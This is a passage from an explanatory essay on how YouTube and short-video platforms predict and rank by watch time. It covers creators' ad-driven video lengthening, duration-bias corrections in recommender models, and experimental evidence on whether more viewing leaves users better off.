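Before November 2015, the number of videos of each length changed smoothly around the ten-minute mark. Afterwards, videos bunched just past it, mainly on channels that had already been making videos of nearly that length. Only channels with ads increased their share of videos lasting ten to fourteen minutes. About a quarter of them (2,513) raised that share by at least five percentage points. In a random sample of 500 channels with ads, the average number of ad breaks in videos of ten minutes or more rose only from 0.86 to 1.04.

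Kerkhof also examined whether the option to show more ads changed what the videos were about. She compared channels by how close their usual video length had been to the ten-minute threshold, rather than by whether they lengthened their videos, because creators who are keen on money may differ in other ways. A creator who usually made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes much more easily than one who made three-minute videos, and neither had chosen that length with the rule in mind. Each additional minute of earlier median length made a channel 2.9 percentage points more likely to lengthen its videos. Kerkhof then estimated the effect of the ad option from the changes in content that accompanied this difference in likelihood.

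The method assumes that a channel's earlier video length affected later changes in its content only by making the threshold easier to reach. Kerkhof's month-by-month results support this, because earlier length had no clear relationship with changes in content before November 2015 and an increasingly strong one afterwards.

She counted a video as mainstream if its tags included one of the top 1 percent of tags by views in its category and month. The option to run more ads made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to upload a mainstream video. In a German summary, *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube* (Kerkhof, 2024), she puts the drop at 22.6 points from an average of 44.8 percent, or about half. Tags are only a rough guide to content because creators write them, but the number of tags per video barely changed.

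Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers consider the number of ads when choosing what to watch. If dozens of channels offer much the same make-up tutorial, a creator who adds ad breaks may lose viewers to a rival with fewer, and a more unusual subject reduces that risk. Consistent with this, the creators also moved away from subjects that many others covered, and comments on their videos came increasingly from the same people. The effect on content appeared only on channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had more to gain from extra ads. Music, comedy and video-game channels hardly lengthened their videos, perhaps because a song or a joke is hard to stretch.

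The effect on quality is harder to judge. The share of viewers' ratings that were likes fell by about 4 percentage points from 91 percent, but Kerkhof notes that some viewers may have been objecting to the ads rather than the videos. Views rose by more than 40 percent in two versions of her estimate, but allowing for each channel's own trend reduced that increase by about a third and left it only weakly significant.

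Lam found that mid-rolls reduce views, but Kerkhof found an increase. Both findings could be true, because Lam compared videos of almost the same length, while Kerkhof followed channels that changed both the length and the subject of their videos. A longer video on a less crowded subject could gain more views than it loses to mid-rolls.

### Ranking and ad room as reasons for longer videos

A creator in 2015 had two reasons to make longer videos. Ranking by watch time rewarded any extra minute that enough viewers stayed for, and the advertising rule rewarded reaching ten minutes.

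Kerkhof's evidence on video length isolates the advertising incentive well. Ranking by watch time cannot easily explain why videos bunched just past ten minutes, why this began in November 2015, or why it happened only on channels with ads. YouTube had been ranking by watch time since 2012, and it ranked channels without ads the same way. Lam, who studied much larger channels, also found videos bunched above the threshold.

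The ranking's own effect on video length is much harder to establish. The 2012 change affected every channel at once and had no threshold, so it left no obvious comparison group. The change could have lengthened videos even though lengths were spread smoothly before November 2015, because a general drift towards longer videos would also produce a smooth spread.

The two incentives are also hard to separate in Kerkhof's results for views. A creator who lengthens a video from eight minutes to eleven can include more ads and may gain watch time per play, which could improve the video's ranking. Kerkhof suggests that YouTube may promote videos with more ad breaks because it takes a share of the revenue. Ranking by watch time could produce the same increase in views without such favouritism.

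YouTube told creators in 2025 that videos are getting longer, but gave no figures. An average length would not show whether advertising or ranking was responsible, since both encourage longer videos. The change of July 2020 offers a better test, because it let creators cut a ten-minute video to eight minutes and keep their mid-roll ads. Many creators should have shortened their videos if they had been stretching them only to make room for ads, but fewer should have done so if the extra two minutes also helped in the ranking. Lam used the change to measure how viewers respond to ads, and did not test how creators responded to it.

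## From 2016: training models to predict watch time and correcting for video length

A recommender has to rank a video before the viewer has seen any of it, so the platform has to predict watch time. The prediction method partly determines whether longer videos rank higher. Engineers have spent a decade making these predictions more accurate and trying to remove the advantage that long videos have simply because there is more to watch.

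### Turning clicks into seconds

In 2016 Covington, Adams and Sargin built YouTube's ranking model on logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that a viewer will click. They used a version called weighted logistic regression. In training, an impression that drew a click counted once for every second the viewer then watched, and an impression that the viewer ignored counted once.

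Suppose the model sees N impressions that look identical to it, and k of them drew a click. Training looks for the p that minimises

*loss = −(total watch time) × log p − (N − k) × log(1 − p)*

and the minimum is where

*p ÷ (1 − p) = total watch time ÷ (N − k)*

The left side is the odds. In an ordinary click model, the odds would equal k ÷ (N − k), but with these weights they are measured in seconds. YouTube wanted the expected watch time per impression, which is the total watch time divided by N. The odds equal the same total divided by N − k, so the two figures are close when clicks are rare.

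Suppose 1,000 impressions lead to 50 clicks, each followed by 200 seconds of watching. The total watch time is 10,000 seconds, so the true mean is 10 seconds per impression. The odds are 10,000 divided by the 950 impressions without a click, or about 10.5, which overestimates the mean by 5 percent. The overestimate would be smaller at a lower click rate. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) puts YouTube's click rate at around 1 percent.

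YouTube's engineers tested the model on impressions held out of training. Whenever it scored an ignored video above one that the same viewer had watched, they counted the time spent on the watched video as mispredicted. A network with no hidden layers mispredicted 41.6 percent of watch time, and one with three hidden layers mispredicted 34.6 percent. Giving clicked and ignored impressions equal weight in the larger network raised the error by 4.1 percent, so unequal weighting reduced the error, but by less than adding the hidden layers did.

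The approximation fails in a feed where videos start automatically. Suppose that 1,000 impressions in such a feed lead to 900 plays of ten seconds and 100 instant swipes. The true mean is 9 seconds, but the odds are 9,000 ÷ 100, or 90, which is ten times too high. The size of the error depends on how many people play the video, so it can change the order in which videos are ranked. If only 500 people in 1,000 play a second video, but for 40 seconds each, its true mean is 20 and its odds are 40. The model would rank it below the first video even though its mean watch time is more than twice as long. If the platform counts every automatic start as a play, the number of impressions without a play, N − k, is zero and the odds are undefined.

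Zhan and colleagues adapted the method for Kuaishou's short-video feed. They treated the longest 40 percent of plays as clicks, then multiplied the odds by the predicted probability that a play would fall outside that group. For the first feed video, the same multiplication gives the correct 9 seconds (90 × 0.1). The correction is incomplete on Kuaishou because the total leaves out any time viewers spend on the shorter 60 percent of plays.

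In a test on 135 million plays, the adapted method's predictions of watch time were off by an average of 66 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for a model that predicted seconds directly. But the adapted method put 69.4 percent of pairs of plays in the right order, compared with 68.4 percent for the direct model. A platform that ranks by watch time alone needs only the order, so a model with larger errors in seconds can still be slightly more useful to it.

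### Tubi and the problem of zeros

Most impressions on a streaming service lead to no viewing, while a few lead to a whole film. This makes it awkward to predict seconds directly by minimising the squared error, the most common approach. If a model predicts five minutes, the squared error is more than 500 times as large when the viewer watches for two hours as when the viewer ignores the title, so a few long viewing sessions can dominate training.

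Tubi, a streaming service that shows films and series with advertisements, had found YouTube's weighting to be its best method so far. Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025), in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*, replaced it with a model that insurers use to predict claims. Most policyholders claim nothing in a given year, and the rest claim widely varying amounts. A Tweedie distribution describes such totals in two steps. A Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events, generates the number of claims M. A gamma distribution, which describes positive amounts, then generates the size C of each one:

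*X = 0 if M = 0, and X = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ if M > 0*

Zheng and colleagues interpret M as the number of interests that a title appeals to and C as the strength of each. One film can appeal to several people who share a television. Tubi cannot check this interpretation because it does not know who is watching. The shape of the data, with a large spike at zero and a long spread of positive values, supports the model more.

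A parameter p, unrelated to the click probability above, sets how quickly the spread of outcomes grows with their average. Tubi's data fitted best at about 1.5, although the match was too loose to pass a formal statistical test. For a prediction m and an actual watch time T, the loss is then

*loss = 2T ÷ √m + 2√m*

The second term pushes the prediction towards zero and is the only term left when the viewer watches nothing, while the first term penalises a low prediction when the viewer watches for a long time. The average loss over many impressions is lowest when m equals the average watch time, counting impressions with no viewing as zero. In the example of 50 clicks in 1,000 impressions, m is then exactly 10 seconds instead of 10.5.

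Squared error has its minimum at the same average, but the two losses differ in how strongly each error affects the model during training. Under the Tweedie loss, an error of a given size has one eighth as much effect on a prediction of forty minutes as on one of ten minutes, so long films are less likely to dominate training.

In a simulation with 10,000 users and 1,000 titles, the Tweedie model produced 10 percent more viewing than squared error and 21 percent more than YouTube's weighting. The gains were far smaller in a one-week A/B test on the real service, where revenue rose by 0.4 percent and viewing time per device by 0.15 percent. The share of users who watched for more than five minutes during the week fell by 0.17 percent. Zheng and colleagues report all three changes as statistically significant.

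Fewer people watched past five minutes, but total viewing rose, so the extra time must have come from people who were already watching a fair amount. Zheng and colleagues consider the lost conversions acceptable in exchange for more revenue. That may be right for the week they measured, but the larger losses may come later, as with Pandora's advertising, and a one-week test can't show whether the viewers Tubi lost would have become regulars.

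### One viewer and two lengths

Predicting watch time accurately does not remove duration bias. Suppose Ana watches a 20-second clip to the end and enjoys it. She then starts a five-minute video, gets bored and leaves after a minute. The long video has three times as much watch time, although she preferred the clip. A model that predicts both watch times perfectly will rank the long video first.

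To apply the main corrections to Ana's viewing, suppose also that the platform knows how long people usually watch videos of each length (all the numbers are invented):

| | 20-second clip | Five-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's watch time, seconds | 20 | 60 |
| Average for videos of this length | 12 | 70 |
| Standard deviation | 6 | 80 |
| Plays no longer than Ana's | 100% | 60% |

The bias can also reinforce itself. If a platform shows long videos more often, it collects more data about them and its model predicts their watch time better. Under YouTube's weighting, long watches also count for more in training. Zhan and colleagues found that Kuaishou's impressions shifted towards longer videos over 11 months. This could be the result of the bias reinforcing itself or of a change in what creators uploaded, and impression counts alone cannot distinguish the two.

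*DVR* (2022) examined the top ten recommendations from models with no correction for length. Many were long videos that people left after a few seconds. Compared with other videos of similar length, the recommended ones held viewers barely better than a random selection.

The simplest correction is completion:

*completion = watch time ÷ video length*

Ana completed 100 percent of the clip and 20 percent of the long video, so ranking by completion puts the clip, her favourite, first. But completion over-corrects for length. A five-second clip can score 100 percent by finishing before she has decided whether to swipe. Four minutes of a five-minute documentary scores only 80 percent, even though it took much more of her attention. A platform that ranked by completion alone would favour very short videos instead of long ones, and creators could raise their scores by trimming their videos.

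### Comparing videos of similar length

Zhan and colleagues argue that video length affects watch-time data in two ways. People naturally spend longer on longer videos, and a predictor of watch time should take this into account. Length also affects which videos the platform shows, and this distorts the training data. Their method, D2Q, is meant to keep the first effect and remove the second.

D2Q sorts videos into groups of similar length and replaces each watch time w with its quantile, the share of plays in the same group that lasted no longer than w. A single model learns to predict these quantiles for all the groups. To rank videos, the system converts each predicted quantile q back into seconds, using the distribution for that video's group:

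*training: q = Φ(w)*

*ranking: predicted watch time = Φ⁻¹(q)*

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of watch time in the length group. Quantiles lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.1 counts the same for a short clip as for a long video, and long watches no longer dominate training. Using more groups makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer plays in each. Kuaishou got its best results with 30 groups, and accuracy fell with 50 or 100.

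Suppose the model correctly predicts Ana's quantiles as 1.0 for the clip and 0.6 for the long video. The last step converts these back into 20 and 60 seconds, so the long video again ranks first. D2Q corrects errors in predicting how long Ana will watch, but it deliberately keeps the advantage that longer videos have in seconds watched. A platform that wanted to favour the clip would have to rank by quantile instead.

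On Kuaishou, D2Q reduced the average error in predicted watch time from 28.2 to 26.5 seconds. Zhan and colleagues then ran a live A/B test for 24 hours, with more than 15 million people in each group. D2Q increased watch time by 0.746 percent compared with direct prediction, while the adapted YouTube method increased it by 0.184 percent. D2Q's gain was large for Kuaishou, where a typical algorithm improvement adds about 0.1 percent, and the company adopted the method. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so these reactions gave no sign that people liked the videos more.

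*DVR* proposes a score that ranks by relative performance instead. Watch-time gain measures how far a play lies above or below the average for videos of similar length:

*gain = (watch time − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

Ana's clip scores (20 − 12) ÷ 6, or about 1.3. The long video scores (60 − 70) ÷ 80, or about −0.1, so the clip ranks first. A platform can train a model on the gain or apply the formula to an existing model's predicted watch times.

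The formula still favors long videos at the top of the scale. The clip is only 20 seconds long, so its gain can't exceed 1.3 unless the viewer replays it. If Ana finished a five-minute video, its gain would be (300 − 70) ÷ 80, or about 2.9. Quantiles avoid this problem because a complete play reaches 1.0 in either group. However, they give every complete play the same score, whether the viewer had lost interest or would have liked to keep watching.

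### Videos that end too soon

*Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) tries to tell those viewers apart. Counterfactual watch time is how long someone would have watched if the video had been long enough. What the platform observes is

*watch time = the smaller of counterfactual watch time and video length*

When Ana leaves the long video after a minute, the platform observes her counterfactual watch time directly. When she finishes the 20-second clip, it learns only that her counterfactual watch time is at least 20 seconds. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, since they know only those patients' minimum survival time. The Counterfactual Watch Model (CWM) has to estimate the missing part from data on the viewer and the video.

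CWM then converts the estimate into a measure of interest. It assumes that watching has a cost and that people would stop once they had got the most benefit. The paper reports better recommendations on three datasets and in an online A/B test.

The counterfactual is harder to interpret for an actual video. A 20-second joke stretched to three minutes would be a different and probably worse joke. The clip about the dripping tap is useful partly because it ends once the tap is fixed, and someone who needs nothing more after a minute may value it as much as a film they would watch all evening. Such videos can benefit viewers a great deal even when their counterfactual watch time is short. Like Goodrow's case for watch time, counterfactual watch time suits music and comedy better than instructional videos.

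### The video's audience and the viewer's habits

Watch times differ partly because of video length, but also because of viewers' habits. Some people let almost everything play, while others swipe constantly, so 30 seconds from an impatient viewer may indicate more interest than a minute from someone who has put the phone down and left it playing.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, describe a method that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, developed to account for this. It compares each watch time with two baselines:

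*video score = share of this video's plays that were no longer*

*viewer score = share of this viewer's plays of similar-length videos that were no longer*

The video score doesn't require grouping videos by length because it compares people who watched the same video. For the viewer score, the experiments used a small number of length groups, such as four.

Suppose that 80 percent of people leave the five-minute video within a minute, but Ana usually gives videos of that length more time, so that only 40 percent of her plays are as short as this one. The video score is 0.8 and the viewer score is 0.4. To combine them, the method converts each into a position on the standard normal curve:

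*z = Φ⁻¹(score)*

*combined score = Φ((z for viewer + z for video) ÷ √2)*

In these formulas, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ana's two z values are −0.25 and 0.84, which give her a combined score of about 0.66. Dividing by √2 is exactly right only if the two scores are independent, which is doubtful because both are calculated from the same watch time.

The video score removes differences in quality between videos along with duration bias. It compares each play only with other plays of the same video, so, leaving ties aside, every video's scores average one half, whether the video is good or bad. Liu and colleagues treat popularity as a distortion to remove, but a video can be popular because it is good. The viewer score keeps information about quality because it compares different videos watched by the same person, which is a strong reason to use both scores.

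Liu and colleagues compared the main methods on about 1.4 million plays from a public Kuaishou dataset. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly by watch time, using the simplest of the four networks they tried. Random guessing would get 50 percent.

| Method | All pairs of plays | Two viewers of one video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of seconds | 67.8% | 63.9% |
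| Completion | 56.8% | 67.5% |
| YouTube's weighting | 45.7% | 51.7% |
| Watch-time gain | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| D2Q | 68.9% | 67.6% |
| CWM | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| Viewer and video baselines combined | **71.8%** | **67.9%** |

Completion scores badly in the first column and well in the second. When two people watch the same video, its length cancels out, so completion ranks them in the same order as watch time. The correct answer in the first column is the order in raw seconds, so a method that ignores length loses points, and even a perfect measure of interest might score poorly. ByteDance's method converts its scores back into seconds for that column, which restores the effect of length. The first column is therefore a good test of how well a method predicts watch time, but it doesn't reliably show whether a correction has recovered what people wanted.

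YouTube's method scored worse than chance in this test but beat direct prediction in Kuaishou's own test, so its performance depends heavily on how engineers adapt it to a feed without clicks.

In ByteDance's online A/B test, the combined score raised watch time by 0.32 percent and finished plays by 1.11 percent, and cut the skip rate by 0.86 percent. The number of days people used the app rose by 0.03 percent. The viewer score alone raised finished plays more, by 1.33 percent. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error, which matters most for the 0.03 percent rise in days of use.

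### Predicting the whole range of outcomes

All these methods reduce the prediction to a single number. If half the people shown a video leave after 4 seconds and half stay for 36, the best single prediction is the average, 20 seconds, which is wrong by 16 seconds for every viewer.

In *DADF*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied a watch-time predictor and found that, among plays with the same prediction, the average watch time was close to the predicted figure. But the model overestimated plays that turned out to be short and underestimated those that turned out to be long. The pattern remained within groups of similar-length videos, so differences in video length cannot fully explain it. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the platform may have no information beforehand that distinguishes viewers who will leave early from those who will stay.

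Yang and colleagues corrected the predictable part. They left Kuaishou's existing model unchanged and trained a second one to multiply its output by a correction factor:

*corrected prediction = original prediction × estimated factor*

The second model learns from the ratio of actual to predicted watch time, with a separate network for each range of video lengths. It also uses the existing model's predictions of other kinds of engagement. The correction reduced the average error in production by 12.6 percent. In three A/B tests at different points in the system, time spent per device rose by 0.2 to 0.65 percent.

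Another approach is to predict the probability of each possible watch time. A model can then distinguish a video that half its viewers watch for 4 seconds and half for 36 from one that everybody watches for 20. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) combines an exponential curve, which is highest at zero and captures quick skips, with several bell curves that capture partial views, complete views and replays.

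Engineers at VK, a Russian social media company, tried this model and found it fragile. In *Hierarchical Exponential—Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026) report that some bell curves became very narrow around individual training examples, while others merged and added nothing. On VK's data, the model ordered 65.9 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 70.7 percent for direct prediction.

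Their replacement first estimates the probability s that the viewer will skip the video, then describes skips and longer views separately:

*probability density = s × exponential curve + (1 − s) × weighted mix of bell curves*

The expected watch time follows from the same pieces:

*expected watch time = s × average skip + (1 − s) × average longer view*

If a viewer has a 60 percent chance of skipping a video after an average of 2 seconds and a 40 percent chance of watching for an average of 20, the expected watch time is 1.2 + 8, or 9.2 seconds. The platform can use the same model to estimate the chance that the person will watch for at least ten seconds or finish the video. With three bell curves, the new version put 71.9 percent of pairs in the right order, but this fell to 68.4 percent when the curves' starting positions were not evenly spaced.

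VK tested the model for a month and a half on a tenth of its traffic, split equally between the new system and the old one. After the first month it swapped the two groups for two weeks, and the effects were similar. In the first month, these were the changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Skips (under 3 seconds) | −6.23% |
| Watches of at least 10 seconds | +5.75% |
| Videos per session | +9.26% |
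| Total viewing time | −0.03% |
| Likes | +0.10% |
| Dislikes | −8.34% |
| Shares | +14.59% |

VK's model predicted watch time better, and people skipped less and shared more, but total viewing time stayed flat. Zhan and colleagues had reasoned that better predictions should increase viewing, because videos that people watch longer would rank higher. Viewing time may have stayed flat because people had only so much time for the app, and the new system filled it with videos they were less likely to reject.

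Total time was flat, even though people watched about 9 percent more videos in each session. For both to be true, they must have started fewer sessions or spent less time on the average video. Fewer sessions could mean that they found what they wanted sooner or that they had less reason to come back, and the published results don't show which.

Still, a company that judged this experiment only by total watch time would have concluded that it had no effect. Viewers skipped and disliked fewer videos, which suggests that they got a somewhat better selection, although the number of likes hardly changed. Gulevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not correct for duration bias. It describes more precisely how long people are likely to watch, and a longer video can still have the higher expected watch time.

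### If every prediction were right

These methods remove different errors. Tweedie regression avoids the faulty odds and handles the many zeros better. D2Q stops long watches from dominating training. Completion, watch-time gain and CWM are meant to separate interest from video length, and ByteDance's baselines also adjust for the viewer's habits. Predicting the whole distribution of watch times preserves differences that are lost in an average.

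Even if a platform knew exactly how long each person would play every video, ranking by watch time would still place the ten-minute ramble from the earlier example higher than the clip about the dripping tap.

Correcting for length could help the tap clip if people watched it for longer than they watched similar clips. It would help just as much with a clip that promised a surprise in its last second and never delivered one. Viewers would stay to the end, so completion, the quantile and the gain would all be high, and CWM's estimate of whether they had wanted more would only be a guess. Each correction changes which kind of watching counts as a sign of interest, but none can measure, from watching alone, whether viewers were glad to have stayed.

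The experiments also seldom test whether viewers liked what they watched. Most of the offline comparisons score a model on how closely it reproduces watch times, and the A/B tests mainly measure time, plays and button presses. On YouTube's short videos, the amount people watched had barely differed between videos they liked and videos they disliked. A platform needs evidence of what viewers thought of a video to tell the two apart, which is one reason some companies also train models on survey answers.

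## From 2018: evidence on whether more watching leaves viewers better off

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a principle called revealed preference. Someone who chooses an apple over an orange at the same price presumably prefers the apple. Goodrow's case for watch time applies this principle to time, since people who spent an evening on YouTube could have spent it on something else.

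But people sometimes choose things they do not want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. Refilling it would have been right if the bowl had held salad. In their mathematical model, a platform's owners ignore profit and try only to make users happy, but they go wrong because they can observe only how long people stay.

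### A viewer with two selves

The model divides a viewer into a reflective self, who knows when to stop, and an impulsive self, who reacts only to the video on the screen. Four numbers describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the viewer could have done in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self wants another.
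- *p* is the probability that a video sends the impulsive self straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

At first the viewer gains v − W from each video, and this lasts for 1 ÷ (1 − q) videos on average. Once the reflective self has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. The viewer still can't leave until a video fails to trigger the impulsive self, which takes another p ÷ (1 − p) videos on average, and each of them wastes time worth W. Adding the two parts together gives

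*average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)*

*average net gain = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)*

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if it expects a net loss. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| q | p | Videos wanted | Videos not wanted | Session length | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
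| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

Suppose a platform starts in the first row and gradually picks more moreish videos. Sessions grow from 5 videos to 9 and then 14, so every experiment looks like a success, but the viewer's gain falls from 10 to 1. If sessions grow just past 15 videos, a visit is no longer worth it and the viewer quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the point where the viewer gains nothing.

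Two of the rows have sessions of 14 videos, but the viewer gains 1 in one case and 16 in the other. An engineer who sees only session lengths cannot distinguish the two cases. An A/B test would not help, because sessions get longer whether p or q rises.

Choosing the most engaging videos gives viewers close to the best possible result if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all videos are worth about the same to them. Moreishness can even help for a while, if the most compelling videos are also better ones. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging selection can be worse for the viewer only if it is more moreish, or if it keeps people interested for longer with videos that are each worth less. Their example of the second case is a long instructional series where one short clip would have been enough. Goodrow's bow-tie search is the same case, and the viewer loses out without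 any lapse of self-control. Goodrow evidently knew of the argument, because they thank him in the version published in *Management Science*.

The model assumes that viewers foresee how a visit will affect them, so they abandon any platform that would leave them worse off. Someone who underestimates the unwanted part of the session would keep coming back and end up worse off. The model also leaves out habit, although a long session today may make one tomorrow more likely.

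### Paying people to leave

Before the American midterm elections of November 2018, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid some Facebook users to stop using it, to test whether the time they chose to spend there was good for them. They asked 2,743 users how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks, then randomly chose which of those asking for less than $102 to pay. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The result doesn't cover the people who asked for more money, who presumably value Facebook most.

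*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments from the weeks before the 2020 election. They had about 35,000 participants, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). Some people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the control group left for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The magazine Reason (2025) points out that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. In exploratory comparisons, the benefit of leaving Instagram was mainly among women under 25.

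None of these experiments isolates the effect of video. People who left Facebook also gave up news, photographs and contact with friends, and Instagram's short-video feed was only a few months old in 2020. The results still undermine a strict reading of revealed preference, since people demanded money to leave a service and then felt slightly better without it.

### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to estimate how much less people would use their phones if they had perfect self-control. They define addiction as a combination of habit, where using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and used software to record the time each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers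 and YouTube.

To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set a daily time limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override them on the spot. Participants got no reward for using the tool, yet 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Use in the group offered the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone whose viewing always matched their wishes would have little reason to pay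 for such limits. Paying for them is also a choice, so anyone who trusts revealed preference should count it as evidence.

The study's best-known figure is that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. Only 22 of those minutes come directly from the experiment. The other 26 come from a model in which using less today also weakens tomorrow's habit, and depend on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade.

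In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. At the start, about 42 percent did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

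Paying people to cut down raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, the same increase as from four weeks without Facebook. According to the brief, this is between 25 and 40 percent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. People found it easier to concentrate, but happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The time limits raised the index by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

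These results are more relevant to video than those of the Facebook experiments because YouTube was one of the six apps, but they include no separate estimate for YouTube. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys included guidance on setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective. The experiment took place before most of the growth of short video. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population makes the estimated self-control problem larger.

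The study also helps check whether people have the foresight that viewers need in Kleinberg's model. Participants without the payment or the tool underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. So on average, they predicted their lack of self-control fairly well but still gave in to it.

The 2026 brief distinguishes between two kinds of features that watch time cannot separate, because both raise it. Some are so entertaining that people choosing in advance would allow themselves more time, while others are features people use when they are there but would rather not have. Allcott and colleagues say that more research is needed to tell the two apart.

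### Leaving alone and leaving together

A viewer with perfect self-control might still spend time on a service they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, with real money depending on the answers. The researchers first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to leave for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then described a larger study, which would go ahead if two thirds of the students at the university signed up, and asked how much money people would need to leave once the other participants had been asked to leave too. Finally, they asked how much people would pay, or want to receive, to have all the participants leave, including themselves.

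| Four weeks without the service | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed once others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount people would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average user is $55 better off with TikTok than as the only person without it, but $24 worse off than if nobody had it. A conventional study would have measured only the first comparison, shown in the first row, and concluded that TikTok benefits its users. The gap between the two figures implies that being left out costs a user about $79. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked people why they still used the apps, fear of missing out was the most common answer.

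The researchers repeated the design with map apps to check that people weren't just expressing dislike of technology companies. The map apps remained valuable on both measures. Only 57 percent of people who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so their views may not be typical. Participants also saw only about a 45 percent chance that the large Instagram study would happen, though those who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to leave.

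Of the paid deactivation experiments, this one is the most relevant to video because TikTok is almost entirely video. It shows that the time people spend on TikTok depends partly on how much time other people spend there, which neither an A/B test on a few percent of users nor total watch time would reveal. It does not show that an extra hour of viewing harms anyone.

### Asking about each item

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared users' behaviour with their opinions of individual tweets. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see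 more like it.

Users preferred the tweets from the engagement ranking to those in the chronological list by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement ranking also picked tweets that readers judged angrier, by 0.47, and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the service. The extra time therefore came with almost no gain in what users said they wanted to see, and with political tweets they liked less.

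Twitter was mainly text, and its ranking combined ten kinds of engagement, so the audit is at best indirect evidence about watch time. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that is also indirect evidence at best. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. The altered feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

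*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for video, using a month of Kuaishou viewing in 2022 by 7,601 users who had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. The share of the video watched had the same distribution for flagged and unflagged videos. In both groups, many plays ended almost at once, and another cluster ran to about the full length. A model that predicted this share perfectly therefore could not use it to avoid the videos these users said they did not want.

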